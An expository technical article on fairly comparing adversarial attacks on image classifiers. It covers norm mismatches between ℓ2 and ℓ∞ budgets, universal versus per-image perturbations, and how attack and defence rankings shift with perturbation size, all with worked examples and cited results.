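*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) concludes from the inequalities that a classifier that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation up to some ε also withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to the same ε, but the reverse need not hold. The guarantee is weak at the usual budgets. Robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ ensures robustness in ℓ2 only up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the standard 0.5.

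Budgets in different norms can have similar nominal values but allow perturbations of very different sizes. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares PGD at an ℓ2 limit of 64/255 with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and finds the ℓ2 attack weaker at "comparable nominal budgets". The ℓ2 attack is probably weaker because its total budget is so small: changing just 64 values by 8/255 each uses it up. On a 224×224 colour image, the ℓ∞ limit allows an ℓ2 size of up to 12.2, about 48 times the ℓ2 limit. The paper instead argues that an ℓ2 limit spreads the change over all pixels and keeps individual pixels from reaching their maximum, but an ℓ2 limit of 64/255 does let a single value change by 64/255. The paper is right not to treat the smaller drop in performance as evidence of special robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

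### Each attack wins in its own norm

A classifier with two inputs shows how the choice of norm can determine which attack looks better. Suppose its weights are (1, 7) and its output must rise by 1 to change the prediction. A perturbation (a, b) raises the output by a + 7b, so the attacker needs a + 7b = 1.

The smallest perturbation in ℓ2 is (0.02, 0.14), which points along the weights. C&W's ℓ2 attack would return it if the attack ran perfectly. The smallest in ℓ∞ is (0.125, 0.125), which changes both inputs equally, and FGSM would produce it at ε = 0.125. An attack that minimised ℓ1 would change only the second input, which has the larger weight.

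| Perturbation | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.143) | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| (0.02, 0.14) | 0.16 | 0.141 | 0.14 |
| (0.125, 0.125) | 0.25 | 0.177 | 0.125 |

Each perturbation is smallest in the norm it was built for. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.13, FGSM succeeds and C&W fails because its perturbation is too large. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.15, the result is reversed. In each case, a table of success rates would show 100% for one attack and 0% for the other, although both solved their own problem exactly.

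When inputs have thousands of values, switching norms penalizes FGSM and C&W's ℓ2 attack unequally. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution, the smallest FGSM perturbation that changes the prediction is about 25% longer in ℓ2 than the best possible one. The best ℓ2 perturbation is about three times as large in ℓ∞ as the best possible one, because it changes each input value in proportion to its weight and a few weights are much larger than the rest. If real networks behave similarly, judging C&W's ℓ2 attack in ℓ∞ is more unfair than judging FGSM in ℓ2.

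### Whether one conversion factor can work

For a linear classifier, a single factor converts distances from one norm to another. Göpfert and colleagues give the distance from an image to the boundary as the required change in output divided by a norm of the weights: the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 distance and the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ distance. With weights (1, 7) and a required change of 1, these distances are 1/√50 and 1/8. The ℓ2 distance is 1.13 times the ℓ∞ distance for every image, so the robustness curve in one norm is a stretched copy of the curve in the other. The factor depends on the classifier, though, and is 1.41 for weights (1, 1).

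This rule fails when the boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues built an example in which the boundary is a parabola and every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. Robust accuracy falls from 100% to zero at a single ℓ2 budget, but it falls in steps as the ℓ∞ budget grows, because the points' ℓ∞ distances differ. Rescaling the budget axis of one curve therefore cannot produce the other. Deep networks also have curved boundaries, so any conversion factor for them is at best an average over images.

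The results of Carlini and Wagner allow a rough estimate of that average, because they attacked the same networks with separate ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of their attack. Both versions always succeeded. With the target class chosen at random, the mean sizes were:

| Dataset | Mean ℓ2 size, ℓ2 attack | Mean ℓ∞ size, ℓ∞ attack | Ratio | √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 0.16 | 11 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 25 | 55 |
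| ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.006 | 160 | 518 |

(The ImageNet network takes images of 299×299 pixels, so its √d is larger than the 388 above.)

The ratios are well below √d, and their share of it falls from 46% on CIFAR-10 to 31% on ImageNet. At a ratio of 25, the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 size of about 0.8. At a ratio of 160, the ImageNet budget of 4/255 corresponds to about 2.5. The usual ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 3.0 are much closer to these values than to the maximum sizes of 1.74 and 6.09, so the standard ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets may be about equally difficult for an undefended network.

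The ratio between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances may differ for a defended model. Pintor and colleagues found a slightly smaller median ℓ2 distance on an MNIST model trained against ℓ∞ attacks than on an ordinary model. If that training increased the model's ℓ∞ distances, as it was meant to, it also lowered the ratio of ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distance. A conversion factor measured on ordinary networks would then give the wrong ℓ2 budget for the defended model, and defended models are the ones researchers most want to test.

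An older conversion divides the ℓ2 size by √d, which gives the change per value if the attack had spread its perturbation evenly. According to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the first paper on adversarial examples used this quantity and called classifiers non-robust when it seemed small enough, without deriving a threshold. For the CIFAR-10 figures above, the conversion turns an ℓ2 size of 0.33 into 0.006, less than half the ℓ∞ size of 0.013 that the ℓ∞ attack needed. The smallest ℓ2 distance divided by √d is never larger than the smallest ℓ∞ distance, so the conversion can underestimate the ℓ∞ distance but never overestimate it.

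### An early attempt to equalise the perturbation

Few experiments have measured the same perturbations in two norms. In an early one, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, 2020) compared the directions in which different attacks move an image, not the complete attacks. They made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples in each setting against an ordinary ImageNet network and counted the steps until the prediction changed.

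In one setting, they multiplied every direction by the same constant, as attack code commonly does. In the other, they rescaled each step so that its absolute changes always added up to the same total. The average number of steps was:

| Direction of each step | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of that gradient, as in FGSM and PGD | 80 | 116 |
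| Gradient of the target's logit | 134 | 80 |
| C&W's loss | 126 | 95 |

The sign direction is the fastest in the left-hand column and the slowest in the right-hand column. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that it only seemed fast because taking the sign makes each step much larger. That explains the left-hand column well, but the right-hand column isn't neutral either, because fixing the sum of absolute changes fixes the ℓ1 size, and sign steps do badly under an ℓ1 limit.

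The two-input classifier shows why. When both steps have an ℓ1 size of 1, the step along the weights (1, 7) is (0.125, 0.875) and raises the output by 6.25, while the sign step is (0.5, 0.5) and raises it by 4. When both have an ℓ∞ size of 1, the step along the weights raises the output by 7.1 and the sign step raises it by 8. If Ozbulak and colleagues had given the steps equal ℓ∞ sizes, the sign direction would probably have done much better.

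Their measurements of total size fit this account. The cross-entropy gradient needed the least ℓ2 change on average, while the sign direction gave much smaller ℓ∞ sizes than the others. Which direction gave the smallest perturbation therefore depended on the norm. The experiment didn't use C&W's normal search for a small δ, so the figures don't show how large a complete C&W perturbation would be.

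Newer benchmarks don't fill this gap. AttackBench, for example, records each perturbation only in the norm it is testing.

### What papers do about the mismatch

Some papers set no limit for minimum-norm attacks. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, compared seven attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images. They set an ℓ∞ limit of 10, presumably on the 0–255 scale, but did not apply it to C&W or DeepFool. Besides the usual fooling rate, they measured how often an attack pushed the original label out of the model's top K guesses, and took the area under the curve for K up to 100. On this measure, PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83 on the four networks, and C&W scored 0.02 on all of them.

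C&W's low score doesn't mean it is weak. Mopuri and colleagues explain that C&W and DeepFool usually just swap the model's top two labels. DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place. PGD keeps raising the loss within its budget after the prediction has changed, so it is likely to do far better on a measure that rewards larger errors. C&W also scored higher when the researchers raised its learning rate, but its perturbations grew too. Mopuri and colleagues warn that C&W's performance can vary strongly with perturbation size.

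To make the comparison fairer, they chose a version of C&W whose average perturbation was comparable to that of the other attacks. But perturbations with the same average size in one norm can have very different sizes in another. Matching an average also works against the purpose of a minimum-norm attack. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack needed a mean size of only 0.32 to cause any error on their ImageNet network. An FGSM perturbation with an ε of 10/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 20 on that network's images, so C&W's perturbations would have to be about 60 times as large as necessary to match it.

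Other researchers keep the mismatch and warn readers about it. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) attacked a classifier of one-second spoken commands. They tested four methods of controlling how often the classifier gave each answer over many inputs, using DeepFool, FGSM, PGD and C&W as the underlying attacks. For FGSM and PGD, they limited the ℓ∞ norm instead of ℓ2, to fit the way these attacks build their perturbations. They chose values of ε for each attack that covered a representative range of fooling rates.

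Vadillo and colleagues state that the settings are "not necessarily comparable or equivalent" across attacks, and that readers should use the results to compare the four methods, not the attacks. This is reasonable for their purpose, because all four methods use the same underlying attack and limit in any one comparison, so the choice of norm doesn't favour any of them. The same approach wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know whether PGD beats C&W.

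*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) comes closer to answering that question because it runs both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of PGD alongside an ℓ2 C&W attack. A reader can compare C&W with PGD in the same norm, though the effort is still unequal because PGD takes 50 steps and C&W only ten.

### Using a version made for the norm

The most direct remedy is to choose one norm and run a version of each attack designed for that norm. This is easy for FGSM and PGD in ℓ2, where they follow the gradient instead of its sign. On the two-input classifier, an ℓ2 version of FGSM with a budget of 0.141 produces (0.02, 0.14), the same perturbation C&W would find, so the apparent difference between the attacks came entirely from the norm.

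C&W is harder to adapt to ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner first tried replacing the ℓ2 term in their objective with the ℓ∞ size, but this term penalises only the largest change. If one value has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, gradient descent shrinks the first and may increase the second. The next step may do the reverse, and the search makes almost no progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack reduces τ by 10% and continues from the current solution.

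Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones only within a norm, and searched for the smallest successful ε for FGSM and for an iterative version close to PGD. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest wrong class as the target, their ℓ2 attack needed a mean perturbation size of 0.17, a fifth of DeepFool's 0.85. In ℓ∞, their attack needed 0.0092, slightly more than the iterative attack's 0.0078 but less than FGSM's 0.015. With a random target class, their ℓ∞ attack needed slightly less than the iterative attack, 0.013 against 0.014. A paper that reports a result for "C&W" should therefore specify which version was used, because the evidence for the ℓ2 attack's strength doesn't apply to the ℓ∞ one.

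### Reporting one table per norm

A researcher who cares about several norms can repeat the comparison in each and report the results separately. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues specify the norm for each test, along with the model, the images and the query limit, and publish a separate ranking for each norm.

The best mix of attacks does change with the norm. With 4,000 queries to divide, the automatic procedure of Scionis and colleagues chose:

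| Norm | Queries per attack |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 3,200; PDPGD 600; FMN 200 |
| ℓ1 | APGD-min 2,900; PDPGD 800; FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | APGD-min 1,600; PDGD 1,400; Alma 1,000 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD-min 3,200; FMN 800 |

Some of these differences come from the attacks' design, since σ-zero works only in ℓ0 and PDGD only in ℓ2. But FMN works in all four norms, and its share of the queries ranges from zero in ℓ2 to a fifth in ℓ∞. Averaging results across norms, as the DeepSec benchmark did, would hide such differences.

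Separate tables require more computation and may not produce an overall winner. If PGD leads in ℓ∞ and C&W in ℓ2, the reader has to decide which kind of change matters. Göpfert and colleagues argue that this choice should be explicit and based on the perturbations a model needs to withstand.

### Converting sizes and stating the bias

Sometimes a reader has only published results in different norms and can't rerun the attacks. The inequalities can still settle some comparisons. Suppose a paper reports PGD's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and also gives the ℓ2 distance that C&W found for each image. The reader can count C&W's successes at two ℓ2 limits:

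- At 1.74, C&W may use any perturbation that PGD may use, and many others. If PGD still fools more images, it searched better than C&W.
- At 0.031, every perturbation open to C&W is also open to PGD. If C&W still fools more images, it searched better than PGD.

In any other case, the comparison is undecided. This will happen often with ordinary networks, because C&W's mean ℓ2 size of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 lies between the two limits. The upper limit is more useful for robust models, on which C&W may well fail at 1.74.

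If the adversarial images are available, the reader can measure each C&W perturbation in ℓ∞ and count the successes within 8/255. Every success counted this way is genuine, but the total understates what an ℓ∞ version of C&W could do, perhaps severely, given the threefold excess in the linear example. The count can therefore show that C&W beats PGD in ℓ∞, but not the reverse. A paper that records each perturbation's size in both norms makes this check possible with almost no extra work.

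## Can a universal perturbation be compared with per-image attacks?

Attacks with the same norm and ε can still have different tasks. PGD uses gradients computed on one image to fit δ to that image, whereas an attacker using a universal perturbation must choose δ before knowing which images it will be applied to. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, give the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which adds the same pattern to everything the camera records. At equal ε, a universal perturbation will nearly always cause fewer errors than PGD, but that difference is weak evidence about how well the universal attack searches for δ.

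### The original algorithm

The attack comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. The attacker needs a set of images to fit δ on, a norm, a budget ε and a target fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes). The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If the classifier already gives x + δ a different label from x, leave δ alone.
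3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change r, in ℓ2, that moves x + δ across a decision boundary.
4. Add r to δ and project the sum onto the ball of radius ε.
5. After a full pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it has reached the target, or else make another pass.

The projection in step 4 may undo part of the change that the current image needed, and the update for a later image may move δ in the opposite direction. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the loop is not guaranteed to converge. Although step 3 uses a minimum-norm attack, the whole algorithm is a fixed-budget attack with a stopping rule and does not look for the smallest universal perturbation. Taking the images in a different order gives a different δ, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that such perturbations point in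 almost unrelated directions.

They fitted δ on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 50,000 others. Their budgets were 10 in ℓ∞ and 2,000 in ℓ2 on the 0–255 scale, or 10/255 and 7.8 on the 0–1 scale. Both are about two and a half times the standard ImageNet budgets. The fooling rates on the test images were:

| Network | ℓ∞, ε = 10 | ℓ2, ε = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
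| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

### Projected gradient steps over batches

Later versions drop DeepFool and run PGD on the average loss over many images:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Each step follows the sign of the gradient averaged over a batch of images. Apart from the averaging, this is ordinary PGD.

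The averaging creates a problem, though, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. A δ that gives two images losses of 20 and 0.1 has a higher average loss than one that gives both a loss of 3, but it probably fools the model on only one image, while the other δ probably fools it on both. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss. Mummadi and colleagues do the same, and set the cap so that lowering the correct class's probability below 20% doesn't increase the loss further.

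Shafahi and colleagues compared their version with the original at ε = 10, using the same 5,000 fitting images and ten passes for each. On Inception-V1, test accuracy fell from 69.7% to 40.7% under the original algorithm and to 19.8% under theirs. On VGG-16, it fell from 70.9% to 36.0% under the original and to 22.5% under theirs. Their version was about 20 times faster on Inception-V1 and 6 times faster on VGG-16.

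Universal attacks vary widely in strength. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists fooling rates on VGG-16 from 47.1%, for a method that uses no training images, to 97.4%. The original algorithm's rate is 78.3%.

### Why equal ε is not an equal task

In a simple example, an attacker can move two images, A and B, along a single line. The classifier gets A wrong once it has moved by +2, and B wrong once it has moved by −2. A per-image attack with ε = 2 can move each image in the direction it needs, so it succeeds on both. A universal attack must shift both images by the same amount. A shift of +2 or −2 fools only one of them, so the success rate is 50%. A larger ε doesn't help, because moving A towards its boundary moves B away from its own.

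*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) studies this situation formally. Each image has a margin that is negative when the classifier is wrong. The margin is 2 − δ for A and 2 + δ for B. At ε = 3, either margin can fall to −1 if the attacker treats the images separately. To fool both with one δ, the attacker has to make both margins negative. But the margins always add up to 4, so the larger one is never below 2, and no shared perturbation can fool both images at any ε. A method that checks the images one at a time could not prove this, because it would find each of them vulnerable.

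In an image with thousands of values, the required changes are rarely exact opposites. If two images with flat decision boundaries need changes of length 2 at right angles to each other, one δ of length about 2.8 fools the classifier on both, and n such images need a δ of length 2√n. In ℓ∞, a shared δ can be no larger than the per-image changes. If image A needs a change of 2 in one pixel value and image B needs a change of 2 in another, δ can make both changes and still have an ℓ∞ size of 2.

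Universal perturbations work on real networks because the decision boundaries near many images have similar orientations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to fool a network on a typical ImageNet image, ten times their budget of 2,000. They also computed the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each of many images, and found that these perturbations are mostly combinations of a small set of directions. A random perturbation of norm 2,000 built from the 100 most important of those directions fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same norm without that restriction.

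Whatever the network, a per-image attacker can't do worse than a universal one if both search perfectly:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \text{error}(x+\delta) \;\le\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \max_{\delta}\; \text{error}(x+\delta)$$

Here "error" is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it's right, and δ stays within ε on both sides. The proof in Mummadi and colleagues is that the per-image attacker can always use the best universal δ on every image. So if a universal attack causes more errors than PGD on the same images, in the same norm and at the same ε, the PGD run was poor.

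Some tasks fall between universal and per-image attacks. Mummadi and colleagues divide a batch into groups and give each group its own δ. With perfect searches, merging pairs of groups never increases the errors. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, give each image its own worst perturbation from among those that fool at least k images. Raising k brings the result closer to the true universal damage, as long as k doesn't exceed the number of images that the best universal δ fools.

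### Searching over a shared ε

A per-image search gives every image x its own distance, and the success rate at any ε follows by counting. A universal attack has no such distances, because whether δ fools x depends on which other images the attacker fitted δ to. The search has to run over one ε for all the images, with a target error rate r:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{uni}}(r) = \text{the smallest } \varepsilon \text{ at which a single } \delta \text{ causes errors on a share } r \text{ of images}$$

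Mummadi and colleagues do this by bisection between 0 and 255, fitting a new δ at each of ten values of ε. On CIFAR-10, each fit takes 200 batch PGD steps, with a step size that starts at about a tenth of ε and then shrinks. For a target of 75%, the required ε was 14.9 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 8.4 for an undefended network on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

These figures are upper bounds and may be loose. Shafahi and colleagues caused an 86% error rate on a different undefended CIFAR-10 network at an ε of only 8. In Mummadi and colleagues' results, three defended models with similar training settings had minima of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. It seems more likely that some of the second model's fits failed than that it is really so much more robust.

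A universal perturbation may also be unable to reach the target success rate at any ε. In the two-image example, the success rate never exceeds 50%. With real images, clipping guarantees some success when ε is very large, because an ε of 255 lets δ turn every image white. The classifier then gives every image the same label, which is wrong for 90% of images if there are ten equally common classes. On CIFAR-10, a universal perturbation can therefore always reach a target of 75%, but it may not be able to reach 95%.

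Much smaller universal perturbations can reach a similar ceiling, because they tend to push most images towards one or a few labels, and images already classified that way keep their label. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports best fooling rates of 89.8% to 90.8% on four CIFAR-10 networks and 98.4% to 98.9% on four CIFAR-100 networks. A single favoured label would allow about 90% with 10 classes and 99% with 100. Per-image attacks have no such ceiling, so a target fooling rate of 50% or 75% is safer for a comparison than one close to 100%.

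### Refitting δ or rescaling it

Fitting a new δ at every ε is expensive, and a researcher may prefer to fit one δ and multiply it by different factors. The two methods can give very different curves. Suppose that 30 images out of 100 need a change of −1 along a line, and the other 70 need +3. The success rates are:

| ε | Refitted at each ε | Fitted at 1, then rescaled | Fitted at 3, then rescaled |
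|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The best direction for δ changes with ε, but rescaling δ changes only its length. For CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted δ at an ℓ2 size of 2,000, where it fooled 85% of images, and rescaled it to draw the rest of the curve. That is good enough for comparing δ with random noise, which was their purpose. But PGD searches afresh at every ε, so comparing its curve with a rescaled one would understate the universal attack at every size except the one where δ was fitted.

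Another shortcut has the opposite effect and overstates the universal attack's success. In a separate experiment on training networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fixed the direction of δ but, for each image, used the smallest multiple of it that fooled the network. An attacker can choose that multiple only after seeing the image, so a curve built from these multiples would count successes that no single δ achieves.

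### Budgets that suit one attack and not the other

According to Shafahi and colleagues, universal attacks on ImageNet usually use an ε of 10 on the 0–255 scale, while per-image attacks often do considerable damage to ordinary networks at 2. In the experiment by Pintor and colleagues, PGD fooled two undefended ImageNet networks on about half of the images with an ε of only 0.0004 on the 0–1 scale. The usual universal budget, 10/255, is 98 times as large.

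With ε set at PGD's median distance, a universal perturbation would change almost no labels. At 10/255, PGD would probably fool the model on nearly every image and FGSM might come close, so their results would barely differ. Even with accurate numbers, the universal attack would look useless at the first budget and nearly as strong as PGD at the second.

On CIFAR-10, how strong a universal attack looks at the usual ε of 8 depends on the model. Shafahi and colleagues' universal attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary network from 95.2% to 13.8%, but it cut the accuracy of a model adversarially trained with PGD only from 87.3% to 86.1%. Mądry and colleagues' model, which had the same clean accuracy and is probably the same one, fell to 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

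Raising ε until the universal attack works on a defended model can make the perturbation so large that a wrong answer no longer counts against the classifier. Mummadi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that needed an ε of 44.1 before a universal perturbation caused 75% errors. For some of their most robust models, the perturbation completely hid the cat in their example picture, and they say a person couldn't have classified it either.

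### What a paper has to state

The fooling rate is the share of images whose prediction changes under the perturbation δ, and the error rate is the share that the model classifies incorrectly. Shafahi and colleagues prefer to report accuracy, because the fooling rate also rises when δ changes a wrong prediction to the correct one. Xu and Singh define a universal perturbation by changed predictions but, in the same paper, use errors against the true label to define their groups of k images.

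**Fitting and test images.** PGD fits δ to the image it attacks, so it doesn't need to generalise. A universal perturbation does, and only its success on unseen images counts. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled more than 30% of GoogLeNet's test images after fitting on 500. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) puts the rate at about 50% for 2,000 fitting images. Huang and colleagues varied the number for a ResNet50 at ε = 10/255, and also tested a version in which δ consists of one small patch repeated 64 times:

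| Fitting images | Ordinary δ | Repeated patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 22.0% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 23.2% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 80.3% | 92.7% |

The jump from 23.2% to 80.3% may not come from the extra images alone. Huang and colleagues' standard settings are 20 passes in batches of 100. If they kept these settings throughout, the fit on 100 images had 20 updates and the fit on 1,000 had 200. Shafahi and colleagues partly avoided this difference by making more passes over smaller sets, up to 100 passes for 500 images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) also tests the choice and amount of fitting data, along with the loss function.

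**Fitting queries.** Fitting a universal perturbation for ten epochs on 5,000 images takes about 100,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes separately. Twenty-step PGD takes about 40 queries per image, so it would use the same number on 2,500 images. Beyond that, the universal attack uses fewer queries in total, because it only has to add δ to each new image. A per-image query count for the universal attack means little unless the paper gives the number of images over which the fitting queries are averaged.

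On CaffeNet, random noise with the same ℓ2 size as the universal perturbation (2,000) changed 10% of the labels, while the perturbation changed 85%, so most of the perturbation's effect came from its direction, not its size. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a later paper that tests the method on a small image dataset, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 2,000 fooled a network on a picture of a cat, while random noise needed a size of 8,000. Without a random-noise baseline, a rate such as the 19.9% for a perturbation fitted to a single image is hard to interpret, because noise might account for half of it.

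### An attack that shrinks δ as it searches

A recent method changes ε during the fit. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, use an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations, selects the better ones, mixes them in pairs and makes random changes. Each candidate's score is

$$\text{misclassification} - \lambda \max(0,\; \|\delta\| - \varepsilon_g)$$

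where λ sets the weight of the penalty and the limit ε_g falls from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. The search thus reduces size and looks for more errors at the same time, although a candidate already under the limit gains nothing by shrinking further. The norm of δ fell from about 110 to about 40.

Wang and colleagues fitted δ on GoogLeNet alone and tested it on three networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with δ |
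|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% |

An earlier evolutionary attack took 1,408 generations to bring GoogLeNet down to 44.6%, with an average squared change of 394 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. The new method's average squared change is below 50, so it clearly improves on the earlier attack.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the search. In the paper's illustration, misclassification rises from 0.5156 in the first generation to 0.5469 in the last, or from 33 to 35 images in a batch of 64. The first generation is close to random noise, and GoogLeNet gets about 30% of images wrong without any attack. The search therefore seems to have preserved the damage while shrinking δ. That is useful, but testing random noise at the final size would show how hard it was to achieve.

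The perturbation's size also needs converting before it can be compared with earlier work. An average squared change of 50 gives an ℓ2 size of about 2,740 on the 0–255 scale, so the reported norm of 40 is probably in the network's rescaled input units. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed 82% of GoogLeNet's labels at a size of 2,000, which would probably leave its accuracy below 20%. Their attack looks considerably stronger at a similar size, but it had access to gradients.

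The scale of Huang and colleagues' ℓ2 limit of 40 is also unclear. On the 0–1 scale, it would allow every perturbation that an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 allows. Yet their ordinary attack fooled ResNet50 on 66.5% of images under the ℓ2 limit and 80.3% under the ℓ∞ limit. Either the attack searched less effectively under the ℓ2 limit, or the limit is on another scale.

### Measuring the price of sharing

Comparing universal and per-image attacks can show how much the attacker loses by using one δ for every image. Both attacks should use the same model, norm, goal, test images and search method. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) use PGD for both kinds of perturbation in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, so that the only intended difference is whether the images share a perturbation.

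One way to express the price is the gap in accuracy at a fixed ε. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8, it is about 40 percentage points. The other way is to fix the success rate and divide the two values of ε. Mummadi and colleagues' results allow this for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. The attacker wanted the network to output the labels of a different scene, with at least 95% of pixels matching. The smallest ε they found, on the 0–255 scale, was:

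| Model | Separate δ per image | One shared δ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 2.8 | 19.9 | 7 |
| Trained on per-image perturbations | 11 | 62.5 | 6 |
| Trained on perturbations shared by five images | 5.9 | 111.7 | 19 |

The ratios are rough, because every entry is an upper bound and the per-image values are averages over images. Still, the order of the two defended models reverses, with the model in the second row more robust to per-image attacks and the one in the third row more robust to universal attacks. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that this is because a per-image perturbation can weaken the edges in a particular photograph as well as add new patterns, while a shared perturbation can only add patterns, since the positions of the edges aren't known in advance. Training on shared perturbations would therefore mostly teach the network to ignore added patterns.

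A researcher could also hold ε fixed and increase the number of images that share each δ. Park and colleagues varied this number to see how the perturbations change. They added targeted perturbations to images from ten classes, labelled each image with its target class, and trained new networks on the result. The networks classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when the researchers fitted each δ to one image, 34.3% when they fitted it to 16, and 19.1% when they fitted it to 256. So perturbations fitted to as few as 16 images differ a good deal from per-image ones.

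## Does the ranking change with the perturbation size?

The ranking of two attacks, or of two defended models, can reverse when only ε changes. This happens when their curves of accuracy against ε cross, and a result at 8/255 is then a poor guide to the ranking at 4/255 or 16/255.

Rankings of both attacks and defences can reverse as the perturbation size changes, but the evidence is stronger for defences. Researchers rank attacks by their success rates on one model, and defences by the robust accuracy of several models under the same attacks.

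### Rankings of attacks

In their 2021 evaluation, Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of the basic iterative method (BIM, or PGD without the random start) and a momentum attack, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, reversed as the perturbation size grew. On CIFAR-10, the momentum attack had the higher success rate at each ℓ2 size until both attacks were close to 100%, after which BIM was ahead.

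When success rates are this close to 100%, the two attacks can differ on only a few images, so the reversal hardly matters at a fixed ε. It matters more when experimenters match attacks by success rate. Even with both attacks run correctly, an experimenter who compares the perturbation sizes needed for 99.5% success may be sampling the curves just past the crossing and would then prefer BIM, while one who compares success rates at a moderate ε would prefer the momentum attack.

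Papers that introduce attacks rarely include enough information for readers to spot a change in ranking. Wu and colleagues surveyed how the papers that introduced 24 attacks made their comparisons. All compared attacks at chosen points, and most used only one. Half also drew curves, but none summarized the curves as a single number.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of attacks at different perturbation sizes. It covers attacks that have no access to the target model's gradients. Thirty of them build the perturbation on the attacker's own source model and then use it against the target. As ε grew, the success rates of most of these attacks rose by similar amounts, so their order stayed much the same.

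Four attacks (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) didn't fit this pattern. They were far ahead of the others at large ε, but their performance dropped more than the others' when ε was small. Zheng and colleagues think this is because these attacks are designed to change the features that make an object recognisable, which takes a larger perturbation than raising the loss. In their example, a picture of a dam, the LGV attack needed an ε of only 0.01 to make the model classify it as a groyne, a similar-looking structure. The four attacks left the model's attention on the dam at that size, but drew it elsewhere at 0.04. A paper introducing one of these four attacks could therefore make it look excellent or mediocre through its choice of ε.

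AutoAttack's standing also depends on whether the comparison uses one ε or many. Scionis and colleagues tested their groups of minimum-norm attacks on 13 defences that they hadn't used to choose the groups. With 12,000 queries per image, the groups did at least as well as AutoAttack on this many defences:

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the reference ε | Average difference at the reference ε |
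|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | groups stronger by 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | groups stronger by 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | AutoAttack stronger by 0.2 points |

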